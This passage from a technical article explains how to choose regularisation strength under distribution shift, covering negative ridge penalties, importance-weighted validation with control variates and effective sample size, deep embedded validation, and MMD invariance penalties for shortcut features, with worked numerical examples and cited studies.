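A positive ridge penalty multiplies each weight by d/(d + λ), which is less than one. A negative penalty inflates the weights by making this factor greater than one. With d = 1 and λ = −0.45, the factor is 1/0.55, or about 1.8. In the example where the coefficient doubles from 1 to 2, the expected weight rises to about 1.8, close to the new coefficient. The weight's expected squared error is then about 0.36, versus 1.1 with no penalty and 1.27 at the source-optimal penalty of 0.1.

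Inflating the weight also magnifies its noise. At λ = −0.45, the noise variance is 3.3 times what it is with no penalty. A negative penalty therefore helps only if larger weights reduce error by more than the extra noise increases it. In the one-feature formula with a doubled coefficient, λ* is negative only when τ is smaller than dβ².

The penalty also cannot be arbitrarily negative. A negative penalty inflates the weights of low-variance features the most. At λ = −0.45, a feature with a variance of 0.5 has its weight multiplied by ten, and the factor grows without limit as the variance falls towards 0.45. When examples outnumber features, the training problem has a unique solution as long as λ is above minus the smallest variance of the training data in any direction. Most software searches only positive values, as Patil and colleagues note, so an analyst using it would miss a negative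 optimum even with labelled target data.

### More features than examples

With more features than examples, many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly. As λ falls to zero, the ridge solution approaches the set with the smallest sum of squares, whose weights are already shrunk towards zero. With 100 examples and 150 uncorrelated features of equal variance, the expected weights are two-thirds of the true coefficients. An explicit penalty shrinks them further.

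A negative penalty can cancel part of this built-in shrinkage. In one setting from *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024), a fit with explicit penalty λ behaves approximately like an ordinary ridge fit with penalty λ + λ_w, where λ_w is an implicit penalty. The best explicit penalty is therefore the usual optimum minus λ_w, which can be negative.

The best ridge penalty can be negative even without distribution shift. In *The Optimal Ridge Penalty for Real-world High-dimensional Data*, Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez (2020) found this in simulations and on real data with far more features than examples, where a positive penalty sometimes gave no improvement over the smallest-weights solution. They also proved that the best penalty is negative in a simplified model of such data.

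Patil and colleagues work out how a shift affects the sign of the best penalty when the numbers of features (p) and examples (n) grow together at a fixed ratio, p/n. The table summarises their results for fixed coefficients. "Aligned" means, roughly, that the coefficients point in directions where the features vary a lot.

| Change from source to target | Fewer features than examples | More features than examples |
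|---|---|---|
| None | Never negative | Negative if the coefficients are sufficiently aligned with the source features, given the noise |
| Covariate shift | Never negative | Can be negative if the coefficients are aligned with the target features; never negative if the target features are uncorrelated with equal variance |
| Regression shift | Negative if noise is very low and the target coefficients are large enough in the direction of the source ones | Negative if the source alignment condition and the condition on the target coefficients both hold |

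For covariate shift with more features than examples, their condition is simplest when the source features are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Let S be the sum of the squared coefficients, which is also the variance of the predictable part of the label in the source. Let S₀ be the variance of that part in the target, v the average variance of the target features and σ² the noise variance. The best penalty is negative if

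S₀ > v × (S + kσ²), where k = (p/(p − n))³

If v is 1, the average feature variance stays the same, and the condition requires the variance of the predictable part of the label to be at least kσ² higher in the target. The shift must therefore put more variance in directions with large coefficients, the same kind of shift that made validation choose too large a penalty on target A.

The simulation has 1.5 features per example and a noise variance of 0.01. The coefficients combine the directions in which the target features vary most and least, so S is 0.5 and S₀ is about 0.83. With k equal to 27, the right-hand side is 0.77 and the condition holds. It would fail if the noise variance were 0.02, because inflating the weights magnifies noise.

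Overshooting the penalty does little harm in this simulation. With these values, the error formula of Patil and colleagues gives an optimal penalty of 0.03 for the source and about −0.004 for the target. Validation therefore picks a penalty with the wrong sign, but this raises the target error only from about 0.224 to 0.229, or roughly 2%. Setting λ to zero is practically as good as using the negative optimum.

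The condition for regression shift compares the target coefficients β₀ with the source coefficients β. If the features are uncorrelated, it requires that, for every μ ≥ 0,

Σ (d_j/(d_j + μ))² β_jβ₀_j > Σ (d_j/(d_j + μ))² β_j²

Here μ is the total shrinkage, explicit and implicit. If all features have the same variance, the condition is Σ β_jβ₀_j > Σ β_j², which holds whenever every coefficient doubles. Patil and colleagues simulated this doubling with half as many features as examples and very low noise, and the best penalty was negative. Without a shift, the best penalty cannot be negative when examples outnumber features.

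These theorems concern the sign of the target-optimal penalty, which does not always determine whether validation picks too large a λ. Validation overshoots if the source optimum is positive and the target optimum is negative, but when both are positive, the theorems do not establish which is larger. In the example with two features, both were positive and validation still chose a λ 34 times the target optimum.

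### Handwritten digits with some digits missing

Patil and colleagues also tested ridge regression on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. The model predicted the digit's value, from 0 to 9, as a number. They trained it on random samples of 64 images, using 1,000 features made by applying fixed random waves to the pixels. They created a shift by removing some digits from the test images only. The best penalties below minimise the average error over 100 training samples.

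| Digits missing from the target | Best λ |
|---|---|
| None | 1.03 |
| 4 | 0.48 |
| 3, 4 | 0.00 |
| 2, 3, 4 | −0.48 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.44 |

The source-optimal penalty of 1.03 is too large for the three middle rows and too small for the last one, even though each step removed only one more digit. Patil and colleagues suggest that removing the 1s reduced the alignment between coefficients and features.

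The experiment is weak evidence about practice. Removing digits changes how often each label occurs, so the shift is not purely a covariate shift and the theorems apply only by analogy. The models also predicted poorly. Patil and colleagues plot squared errors of roughly 8 to 10, while always predicting the average would give 8.25 if all ten digits were equally common. With only 64 training images, the models had learned little, so choosing λ mostly meant choosing how far to shrink them.

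### Tuning on the source or on the target

Tripuraneni and colleagues compare the two ways of tuning in the kind of model that Bombari and Mondelli analysed, a two-layer network whose first layer is random and fixed. Ridge regression fits only the second layer. The units in the first layer are called random features, and their number sets the size of the model. The true rule is linear, with random coefficients of equal variance.

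In the main comparison of tuning methods, the training data have twice as many examples as inputs, and the noise variance equals the variance of the predictable part of the label. The inputs have variance 4 in one-fifth of the directions and 0.25 in the rest. A hard shift moves variance from the first group to the second, so the target depends more on directions in which the training data varied little. An easy shift does the reverse. Both shifts keep the average variance at 1.

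For each model size and shift, Tripuraneni and colleagues calculated the best non-negative penalty for the source and for the target:

- With fewer random features than examples, source validation would undershoot by a wide margin under hard shifts.
- With about two random features per example, the two were equal at every strength of shift.
- With many more random features than examples, they were close, and they came together as the model grew.

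The choice of tuning data also changed how error depended on model size. With λ tuned on the target, adding random features never increased target error. With λ tuned on the source, target error under hard shifts rose over a range of model sizes before falling again. For ordinary ridge regression, Patil and colleagues prove that with the best λ for the target, more examples per feature never increase the limiting target error, whatever the shift. With a fixed λ, more examples can increase the error even without a shift.

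The undershoot in small models probably does not contradict the result for coefficients of equal size, even though Tripuraneni and colleagues assume that the true rule has such coefficients. A small set of random features cannot represent that rule fully, so the equal spread of the coefficients over the inputs likely does not carry over to the second-layer weights, which are the ones the penalty shrinks.

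Tripuraneni and colleagues prove that the two optima agree exactly under three assumptions: the number of random features per example is unlimited, the average input variance is the same in source and target, and the true coefficients are random with equal variance. The best penalty is then

λ* = ρ(σ² − ω)

ρ and ω depend on the activation function, which is the nonlinear step in each unit, and on the average input variance. For the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero, and an average variance of 1, ρ is 0.25 and ω is about 0.36. The best penalty is then about 0.16 when the noise variance is 1. It is negative when the noise variance is below 0.36, because ω acts as a built-in penalty that is already too large for the data. The formula does not include the shift, so ordinary validation is unbiased here if the search includes negative values.

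The second assumption is often reasonable, because many analysts standardise their inputs and many networks have layers that do something similar. The assumption about coefficients is harder to justify. It rules out the case where Patil and colleagues find that covariate shift makes the best penalty negative, so the two papers do not conflict.

### Deep networks

In all of these models, the features are fixed and the penalty affects only the weights on them. A deep network learns its features, and weight decay influences which ones it learns. The values of d_j and β_j are therefore not fixed, so an analyst cannot use τ/β² or the conditions on the sign of λ* to choose the weight decay.

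The reasoning behind the formula applies whenever one penalty strength has to serve features that need different amounts of shrinkage. A shift that changes the features' importance can then raise or lower the best strength. The idea of built-in shrinkage also extends to certain two-layer networks, where Wu and Xu (2020) show in *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ2 Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression* that zero or negative regularisation can help.

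*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that the best weight decay for pretraining language models, judged by later performance on other tasks, is larger than the usual 0.1. That value is a default and not necessarily the one validation would choose, so the result does not establish that validation picks too little regularisation. The models were also trained further on each task, so the experiment measures how well they adapt to new data, whereas ridge theory concerns a model that stays fixed after training.

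Timing matters in deep networks too. A ridge solution depends on the value of λ and not on how the computer reached it. In *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, by contrast, the same total amount of weight decay had very different effects at different stages of training. *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026) trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, for 20,000 steps and measured accuracy on data unlike the training data:

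| When weight decay was on | Accuracy on changed data |
|---|---|
| Never | 15.1% |
| Steps 0 to 5,000 | 15.1% |
| Steps 5,000 to 10,000 | 93.1% |
| Throughout, at a quarter of the strength | 91.2% |

An accuracy of 15.1% is close to chance. Each average comes from only three runs, but the gap is far larger than the variation between runs. An analyst who tuned only λ would miss this effect, whichever data they used for validation.

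Ridge regression with a positive penalty has exactly one solution for each λ, but a deep network can reach several. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) examines small transformers that all do well on data like their training data but follow different rules on other data. Of 30 one-layer models trained without weight decay, 18 learned a rule based on the first symbol of the input, and that rule was right on only about 55% of the changed data. With weight decay, every one-layer model learned a rule based on counting symbols. Ordinary validation gives little reason to prefer either group, because both do well on the source data.

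## Reweighting the validation data

A validation set from the source has the wrong mix of examples for a shifted target. One remedy is to keep the same validation set and trained models but change how much each example counts towards the score. Examples of kinds that are more common in the target count for more, and the others count for less. How well this corrects the choice of λ depends on what changed in the data and on how few examples carry most of the weight.

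### An unbiased estimate of target error

Let p(x) be the density of inputs in the source and q(x) their density in the target. The importance weight of an input is

w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

An input that is three times as common in the target as in the source has a weight of 3. Under covariate shift, source data with these weights give an estimate of target error:

1. Let L(x) be a model's average loss on examples with input x. Because P(y | x) is the same in source and target, so is L(x).
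2. The target error is the integral of q(x)L(x) over all inputs.
3. Since q(x) = p(x)w(x), the target error is also the integral of p(x)w(x)L(x).
4. This integral is the source average of weight times loss. The analyst can estimate it by multiplying each validation loss by its weight and taking the mean.

Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026) note in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed model when the weights are known. In 2007, Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller proposed using it to choose hyperparameters, under the name importance-weighted cross-validation. The procedure is ordinary K-fold cross-validation, except that it multiplies each held-out loss by its weight before averaging.

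The derivation requires overlap, meaning that every input that can occur in the target can also occur in the source. If 30% of the target images are cartoons and the source has none, the weighted average covers only the other 70% of the target, however large the validation set is.

Reweighting also requires the labelling rule to be the same in the source and target data. If the same symptoms indicate a different disease in the target, reweighting patients by their symptoms does not correct the labels.

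Finally, reweighting requires the weights, which analysts usually have to estimate from unlabelled target inputs. Estimating two densities and dividing them works poorly when inputs have many dimensions. A common alternative is to train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. With equal numbers of each, an input to which the classifier assigns an 80% probability of coming from the target has a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4.

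### Weights for a shortcut

Under correlation shift, P(y | x) can change for ambiguous images, so weights based on the input alone may be wrong. An auxiliary label allows a different correction. The source distribution factors as P(y, v)P(x | y, v), where v is the value of the auxiliary label. The balanced distribution, P°, replaces P(y, v) with P(y)P(v) and leaves the images within each group unchanged. The ratio of the two is

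u(y, v) = P(y)P(v) / P(y, v)

The source average of u times the loss is therefore the error on P°. *Optimizing Importance Weighting in the Presence of Sub-population Shifts* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general identity, in which the weights can depend on the label as well as the input. The overlap condition now applies to groups, so every combination of label and shortcut that P° contains must occur in the source. If the source has no images of water birds on land, reweighting cannot make up for their absence.

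The u-weights are much easier to obtain than w(x), because the analyst only has to count the validation images in each group and needs no target data or density estimates. Makar and colleagues also use these weights in their training penalty.

In the bird example, the two types of bird are equally common, and so are the two backgrounds, so P(y)P(v) is 0.25 for every group. Each aligned group makes up 45% of the source and each conflicting group 5%, so the weights are 0.25/0.45 = 0.56 for aligned images and 0.25/0.05 = 5 for conflicting ones. Among 1,000 validation images, the 900 aligned ones have a total weight of 500, as do the 100 conflicting ones.

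Ordinary validation picked model B, which relied heavily on the background, but validation with these weights picks model A. The weighted scores equal the models' accuracies on the balanced distribution, which are 86.0% for A and 73.5% for B.

The u-weights estimate error on P° only. For a target in which one image in ten is aligned, the correct weights would be 0.11 for aligned images and 9 for the rest. If the target kept the source's proportions, the correct weights would all be 1, and ordinary validation would correctly select B. Choosing between these two models by their error on P° gives the right answer for any target in which fewer than six images in seven are aligned.

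### Effective sample size

Weighting makes a validation set less informative, because a few heavily weighted examples determine most of the score. The usual measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

The effective sample size equals the number of examples when all the weights are equal. For the 1,000 bird images, the weights sum to 1,000 and their squares sum to about 2,778, so the effective sample size is 360. The weighted images carry roughly as much information about balanced accuracy as 360 images drawn from P° would.

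With two equally common classes and backgrounds, the effective share of the data is 4a(1 − a), where a is the proportion of aligned images. It falls quickly as the shortcut becomes more reliable in the source:

| Aligned images in the source | Weight of a conflicting image | Effective size of 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 5 | 360 |
| 95% | 10 | 190 |
| 99% | 50 | 40 |

An effective sample of 360 is enough to separate models A and B, whose balanced accuracies differ by 12.5 points. If their errors are independent within each group, A would have the higher weighted score almost every time. Models trained with neighbouring values of λ on a grid often differ by only a point or two, and the result of the weighted comparison would then depend largely on chance.

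### A test with ridge penalties

Kouw and Loog tested whether importance weights lead to the right ridge penalty. They drew 100 source examples from two classes with a single feature. The feature had a mean of −1 in one class and +1 in the other, with a variance of 1 in both. The target classes had the same means but a variance between 0.1 and 4. They fitted a linear classifier to the labels −1 and +1 by least squares, with candidate values of λ from −100 to 500. They added the penalty to the total squared error rather than the average, so with 100 examples a λ of 100 corresponds to 1 in the earlier ridge formulas.

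The table gives the mean λ chosen over 100 repetitions. The last column is a calculation added here for comparison.

| Target variance | Source validation | Validation with true weights | Target optimum | Calculated optimum if the labelling rule had not changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | −46 | 179 | −57 |
| 0.5 | 3 | −33 | −24 | −27 |
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 46 | 102 | 40 |
| 3 | 4 | 72 | 207 | 72 |
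| 4 | 4 | 77 | 296 | 100 |

Source validation picked a λ of 3 to 5 in every row, since it uses no information about the target. This was too large when the target variance was 0.5 and far too small when it was 2 or more. Reweighting with the true weights moved λ in the right direction in all of these cases, but at a variance of 4 it raised λ only to 77, about a quarter of the target optimum.

Kouw and Loog conclude that importance weighting is not a sufficient correction. But their simulation, as they describe it, breaks one of the method's conditions because it does not produce a pure covariate shift. It changes the variance within each class but keeps the means fixed, which changes P(y | x). When the classes are wider, an input of 2 is weaker evidence for the +1 class than it was in the source data.

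A short calculation suggests that this accounts for most of the gap. With 100 source examples, ridge regression gives the feature a weight of about 100/(200 + λ). The best weight on a target with variance σ² is 1/(1 + σ²). The two are equal when λ = 100(σ² − 1), or 100, 200 and 300 for the three largest variances, which is close to the reported optima of 102, 207 and 296. If the labelling rule had stayed the same, the best λ would have been about 40, 72 and 100. Reweighting could be expected to select these values, and with the true weights it mostly came close, giving 46, 72 and 77.

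The calculation matches the reported optima less well at small variances. It gives −50 at a variance of 0.5, where the reported optimum is −24, and −90 at 0.1, where the reported optimum is 179. The estimate of 179 is very uncertain, with a standard error of 137.

In practice the weights also have to be estimated, and Kouw and Loog compared four ways of doing so. At a target variance of 4, a nearest-neighbour method led to a λ of 64, and a ratio of two fitted normal distributions led to 58. KLIEP, which fits the weights by making the reweighted source resemble the target, led to 17. Kernel mean matching, which chooses weights that minimise the MMD between the reweighted source and the target, led to −14, moving λ away from the target optimum.

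Their second test used records of heart patients from hospitals in Cleveland, Virginia, Hungary and Switzerland, each with 123 to 303 patients. Each hospital served as the source for each of the others, giving 12 pairs. Source validation picked a mean λ between 0 and 5. In 10 of the 12 pairs the target optimum was far larger, between 289 and 500. In seven of those it was 500, the largest value they tried, in every repetition, so the true optimum was probably larger still. In the other two pairs the mean optimum was negative but varied widely between repetitions.

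All four weighting methods stayed between −15 and 44 on these data, so they corrected almost none of the error. Nobody knows whether the labelling rule was the same at all four hospitals, and if it differed, even perfect weights could have failed. Kouw and Loog report the penalties but not the resulting errors, so the test does not show how much accuracy a hospital would have lost by using too small a penalty.

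### When a few weights dominate

Even when all the conditions hold, importance weights can vary so much that the estimate is useless. *Robust importance-weighted cross-validation under sample selection bias* (2017) gives an example with one feature. The target is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The source has mean −1 and standard deviation γ, so when γ is small, the source covers only a narrow part of the target.

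The expected effective size of 1,000 source examples is about 370 at γ = 1 and about 23 at γ = 0.8. Below about γ = 0.71, the weights have infinite variance, and a single rare example can dominate a validation set of any size.

The same limit applies to normal distributions generally, where the weights have finite variance only if the target's variance in every direction is less than twice the source's. In the earlier two-feature example, target A gives feature 1 ten times its source variance, so if the features are normally distributed, weighted validation would be too unstable to correct the overshoot. The three largest variances in Kouw and Loog's simulation are also at or beyond the limit, which may be why the true weights fell short of the calculated optimum at a variance of 4.

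Capping large weights makes the estimate steadier but biases it. A milder option is to raise every weight to a power between 0 and 1, where 0 gives ordinary validation and 1 gives full weighting. Zhang and colleagues study such powers for weights in the training loss. If the model can represent the true rule, weighted and unweighted training approach the same coefficients as the data grow, so training weights add variance without removing bias. Validation weights can still help in that case, because the best ridge penalty can depend on the target, as it did in the two-feature example, where the true rule was linear.

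Holstege and colleagues also find that full weights are usually too strong for training on a limited sample. They consider a linear regression with two groups that differ only in their average label. Suppose one group makes up 10% of the training data and 50% of the target, the groups' average labels differ by 1, and the noise variance is 1. With nine features and 100 examples, their approximate formula predicts that training works best when the weights treat the smaller group as 29% of the data. With 1,000 examples, the figure rises to 46%. Their method chooses the training weights that lead to the best score on validation data, and it uses the full weights to compute that score.

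They also cite earlier findings that training weights noticeably affect deep networks only with enough regularisation. This fits the results of Sagawa and colleagues, whose worst-group training helped much more with a strong ridge penalty. Validation weights avoid this limitation because they change only how the analyst ranks finished models.

### Control variates

A control variate reduces the variance of the weighted estimate with almost no bias. It uses the fact that the weights have an average of exactly 1 over the source distribution. If the weights in a particular validation sample average more than 1, the sample contains too many heavily weighted examples by chance, and the weighted loss is probably off in a predictable direction. The corrected estimate is

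weighted loss − c × (average weight − 1)

The best value of c is the covariance between weighted loss and weight, divided by the variance of the weights. With this c, the variance of the estimate is multiplied by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between weighted loss and weight. Estimating c from the same validation data introduces a bias that shrinks in proportion to 1/n and soon becomes negligible.

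The same correction works for accuracy. Suppose the 1,000 bird images include 110 conflicting images instead of the expected 100. The average weight is then 1.044, and model A's weighted accuracy is 89.5%, although its true balanced accuracy is 86.0%. The best c for this model is 0.785, so the correction subtracts 0.785 × 0.044, or 3.5 points, and recovers 86.0%. The control variate would cut the standard error of A's score from 3.9 points to about 2.1.

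These figures overstate the benefit for choosing λ. All the candidates share the same validation images, so an unlucky sample shifts their scores in the same direction. In this example, B's score is also too high, by 2.0 points, so only the difference of 1.5 points affects the comparison.

*Robust importance-weighted cross-validation under sample selection bias* tests the control-variate correction on the choice of ridge penalty, using five folds and 200 candidate values from 0.001 to 1 million. The experiment used 100,000 synthetic datasets, each with 50 source examples. On average, the correction made almost no difference to target error when the weights came from fitted normal distributions. In the tenth of datasets with the most variable weights, the uncorrected method did much worse than usual, but the corrected one did not. On real weather-station data for predicting high-ozone days,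 the corrected method had lower average target error than the uncorrected one. The control variate therefore mainly protects against unlucky samples. It cannot correct for a lack of overlap or a changed labelling rule.

### Weights from learned features

Images have so many dimensions that source and target may barely overlap as raw pixels. You, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, compute the weights from a network's internal features instead. They designed the method, deep embedded validation (DEV), for unsupervised domain adaptation, in which a model learns from labelled source data and unlabelled target data. Many such methods add an invariance penalty that makes the features of source and target inputs more alike. DEV scores each candidate as follows:

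1. Compute the candidate's features for the source training data, the source validation data and the target inputs.
2. Train a small classifier to tell source training features from target features.
3. Turn its probabilities into a weight for each validation example, and multiply the losses by the weights.
4. Apply a control variate, and use the result as the candidate's estimated target error.

Because the candidate has already made the two sets of features more alike, the weights vary less than weights based on pixels.

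You et al. tested DEV on a task with computer renderings as source images and photographs as target images, tuning the learning rate and another training setting. On a second task, with photographs of office objects from three sources, they tuned the learning rate and the strength of an invariance penalty, which ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. The table gives the target accuracy of the chosen models.

| Selection method | Renderings to photographs | Office objects |
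|---|---|---|
| Ordinary validation | 66.4% | 82.6% |
| Importance weights from a pre-trained network's features | 54.7% | 83.7% |
| DEV | 72.4% | 87.8% |
| Target labels | 72.6% | 88.2% |

DEV came within half a point of selection with target labels on both tasks. Without the control variate, its accuracy on the first task was 70.2%, so most of its advantage over ordinary validation came from the adapted features. On that task, using weights computed from the features of a fixed pre-trained network was nearly 12 points worse than using no weights. You et al. attribute this to the large gap between the two domains in those features, which makes the weights unstable. They do not report which penalty strengths each method chose, so the office experiment does not show whether ordinary validation erred towards large or small penalties.

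DEV can misjudge networks that rely on shortcuts, because its estimate is unbiased only if the relationship between the network's features and the labels is the same in source and target. A network can break this condition by discarding information. Suppose its features record only whether a bird's background is water or land. Water and land are equally common in both the source and the balanced distribution, so the features have the same distribution in both and every weight is 1. DEV would then estimate the network's accuracy on balanced images as 90%, which is its source accuracy, when the true figure is 50%. The u-weights would give the correct figure because they depend on the recorded background and the label, not on the network's features.

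### When only the class frequencies change

Under label shift, the correct weight for a validation example is its class's frequency in the target data divided by that class's frequency in the source data.

Volpi and colleagues prove that ordinary validation gives the wrong accuracy in this case unless the classifier is equally accurate on every class. This error can change which model is chosen. In an invented example, classifier 1 recognises 80% of ill patients and 90% of healthy ones, while classifier 2 recognises 60% and 95%. If 10% of patients are ill in the source, their accuracies are 89% and 91.5%, so ordinary validation picks classifier 2. If an epidemic raises the proportion to 50%, classifier 1 is more accurate, at 85% compared with 77.5%.

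The analyst can estimate the new proportion without any new diagnoses. If classifier 1 labels 45% of a new batch as ill and the proportion of ill patients is r, then 0.8r + 0.1(1 − r) = 0.45, so r = 0.5. Volpi and colleagues use a more refined version of this idea to predict each candidate's accuracy on each new batch, then apply the one with the highest predicted accuracy.

They tested it on 29 public datasets, drawing 1,000 batches of 100 examples from each, with widely varying class frequencies. The candidates included four types of classifier with different settings, among them penalty strength. Average accuracy was 74.5% with ordinary validation and 77.1% with predicted accuracy. The two methods did about equally well when class frequencies had changed little, and the gain came from batches with large shifts. Results also varied by dataset. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 76.9% on a set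 of German credit records but fell from 42.3% to 34.9% on a wine-quality dataset.

Some candidates also used unequal class weights in training, which directly affect how well a classifier handles new class frequencies. The gain may therefore come more from these weights than from λ. Whether label shift requires a larger or smaller penalty depends on how λ affects accuracy on the class that becomes more common.

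### Recent tests on medical and engineering data

Newer comparisons find much smaller benefits than You and colleagues did. In *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging*, Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) trained domain-adaptation methods on brain scans and chest X-rays and moved them between datasets in seven combinations. They tried three adaptation-penalty strengths (0.1, 0.5 and 1) for each method and saved 50 versions of the model per training run. The selection procedure had to choose the method, the penalty strength and the saved version together.

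| Selection method | Average target accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary validation | 80.7% |
| DEV | 80.9% |
| DEV-N, a variant of DEV | 81.5% |
| Agreement between candidates | 84.5% |
| Target labels | 90.8% |

Ordinary validation was about 10 points below the best available choice, and DEV closed only 0.2 points of that gap. DEV was 1.1 points better than ordinary validation on the brain scans and 2.2 points worse on the X-rays. Importance-weighted cross-validation on its own was not among the five best existing methods.

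The agreement method collects the candidates that 13 selection scores recommend for each adaptation method. It then averages all their predictions on the target images and picks the candidate that agrees best with the average, rather than estimating target error by weighting. It did best in five of the seven combinations, but it would presumably fail if most of the recommended candidates relied on the same shortcut.

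*SIMSHIFT* (Setinek, Galletti and colleagues, 2026) tested selection methods on networks that predict the results of engineering simulations of hot rolling, sheet metal forming, electric motors and heat sinks. Its 1,508 training runs varied the strength of an invariance penalty. For each of 13 combinations of network and task, the paper reports the pair of adaptation method and selection method that gave the lowest target error. Ordinary validation was part of the best pair in six cases, importance weighting in four and DEV in three.

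These counts come from target errors measured afterwards, so an analyst can't use them to choose a selection method in advance. The benchmark is also a hard case for weighting. Its source and target cover separate ranges of the input settings, such as the thickness of a metal sheet, so the overlap condition fails. The penalty itself was useful, since in all 13 cases the best pair had a lower average target error than training without the penalty.

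How far source validation can be trusted under different shifts is the subject of a third study. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, tuned models that predict a range for each outcome, such as the strength of a concrete mix. They used seven datasets and tuned on unweighted source data. They then measured whether larger gains over the default settings on the validation data went with larger gains on test data, using a rank correlation in which 1 means perfect agreement in order and 0 means no relation:

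| Test data | Correlation with validation gains | How often tuned settings beat the defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Same distribution as the source | 0.33 | 59% |
| Soft shift, mostly with overlap | 0.40 | 58% |
| Hard shift, mostly without overlap | 0.04 | 49% |

Ordinary validation was thus about as informative under a soft shift as under no shift, and useless under a hard one. Weighting could in principle improve on it under the soft shift. Under the hard shift, the target lay entirely outside the source range on five of the datasets, so there were no validation points in the target range to weight. On the other two, the inputs overlapped but the labelling rule had changed.

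Lawal and colleagues did not use weights to choose settings, but they did use them to calibrate one method's ranges, and ran into the same sample-size problem. That method gives no range when the weighted data cannot support one. Under the soft shift, it gave none for 76% of cases in a dataset of yacht hulls, where the effective sample size was 7, and for at most 1% in the four datasets with an effective sample size above 120. On the six datasets where they knew the exact weights, using them did not help, and the method gave no range slightly more often (28% of cases, compared with 26% with estimated weights). Better weight estimates would therefore not have solved the problem, which came from having too few source examples that resembled the target.

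A large effective sample size does not guarantee that weighting is safe, because the formula uses only the source examples. In a dataset of building designs, the effective size was 12 under the soft shift and 47 under the hard one, even though the designs in the hard target had more glazing than any in the source. In a dataset of jet engines with a new type of fault, the effective size was 367, although the link between sensor readings and remaining life had changed.

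## Penalties that make a model ignore a shortcut

Reweighting the validation data changes how an analyst ranks the trained models, but it can't help if they all rely on the shortcut. An invariance penalty changes the models during training. The analyst still has to choose the penalty's strength, λ, and whether a large λ is safe depends on the distribution used to compute the penalty.

### The MMD penalty step by step

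Take the bird photographs, with the background as V. Each training step handles a batch of images as follows:

1. Run each image through the network and record its representation, φ.
2. Split the representations into two sets, one for images on water and one for images on land.
3. Measure how similar pairs of representations are, using a function called a kernel. The usual choice is the radial basis function, k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2γ²). It is 1 when a and b are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth, γ, sets how quickly it falls.
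4. Average the similarity over pairs within the water set, pairs within the land set, and pairs with one image from each. The squared MMD is the sum of the two within-set averages minus twice the between-set average.
5. Add λ times the squared MMD to the training loss.

Suppose each representation is a single number, γ is 1, and a batch has two images on water, with representations 0 and 1, and two on land, with representations 2 and 3. The average similarity is 0.80 within each set and 0.22 between them, so the squared MMD is 0.80 + 0.80 − 2 × 0.22 = 1.16. If the land images also had representations 0 and 1, all three averages would be 0.80 and the squared MMD would be zero.

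In general, the MMD is the largest difference between a function's average on one set and its average on the other, across all functions in a chosen class. The radial basis function's class is rich enough that the MMD is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

The bandwidth γ affects the strength of the penalty as much as λ does. When γ is large compared with the distances between representations, the squared MMD is roughly the squared distance between the two sets' average representations, divided by γ². In the example, raising γ from 1 to 10 cuts the squared MMD from 1.16 to 0.04. Makar and colleagues used bandwidths of 10 to 1,000, which may be why they tried values of λ as large as 10 million. With the kernel above, a λ of 10 million and a γ of 1,000 multiply the squared distance between averages by only 10.

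A shortcut with more than two values needs one comparison for each pair of values, so ten kinds of background would need 45.

### The weighted objective and its assumptions

In correlated data, the water and land sets contain different mixtures of birds. Makar and colleagues correct for this by applying the previous section's u-weights, which mimic the balanced distribution, P°, to both parts of the objective. Training minimises

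Σ uᵢ × lossᵢ + λ × (weighted MMD)²

where the weighted MMD counts each pair of images in proportion to the product of their weights.

Makar and colleagues justify this objective with four assumptions about how the data arise:

- The label and V both influence the image, but neither influences the other. They are correlated for some outside reason, such as where the photographs were taken.
- The label influences the image only through certain features, X*, which V does not affect. Here these are the features of the bird itself.
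- The image always contains enough information to recover X*.
- Every combination of label and V that occurs in P° also occurs in the source.

The possible targets differ from the source only in P(V | y). A model that uses only X* has the same expected error on all of them. Makar and colleagues prove that the best predictor on P° uses only X*, so it is also the best of the predictors whose error does not change across these targets. In the rest of this section, we call it the best robust predictor.

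The assumptions can fail in practice. Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and Robustness in Anti-Causal Prediction*, give the example of diagnosing heart conditions from electrocardiograms, with the patient's age as V. The same condition looks very different in a child and an adult, so no set of features shows the condition without also depending on age.

A small weighted MMD also limits the harm from a shift if the label can be computed from the representation and the loss meets a technical condition. When the MMD on P° is at most τ, the expected loss on any of these targets is less than 2τ above the loss on P°. This bounds only the increase in loss, so a model can satisfy it and still do poorly on P° and every target.

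### Why a large penalty is safe on balanced data

On P°, half the images on each background show water birds. A classifier that identifies every bird correctly therefore produces the same mixture of outputs on water as on land, so the MMD between the two sets of outputs is zero.

Makar and colleagues prove this for linear models in general in their Proposition 3. If a class of models with limited weights contains the best robust predictor, requiring the MMD on P° to be zero does not exclude that predictor, because its score does not depend on V and so has the same distribution for both values of V.

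With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the choice of λ doesn't matter. The best robust predictor minimises the weighted loss and can have a penalty of zero, so it minimises their sum at any λ.

With limited data, λ matters because the penalty reduces the number of ways a model can fit noise. Makar and colleagues compare upper bounds on how flexibly a linear model can fit random labels. Let A be the largest allowed length of the weight vector. Split each image into a component along the average difference between backgrounds, of length at most B⊥, and a remainder of length at most B∥. With n training images, the bounds are

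- A√(B∥² + B⊥²) / √n with a limit on the weights alone
- A × B∥ / √n if the MMD must also be zero

If B⊥ is three times B∥, which might happen when the background fills most of the picture, the second bound is less than a third of the first. These are upper bounds, so they suggest a benefit but don't measure it.

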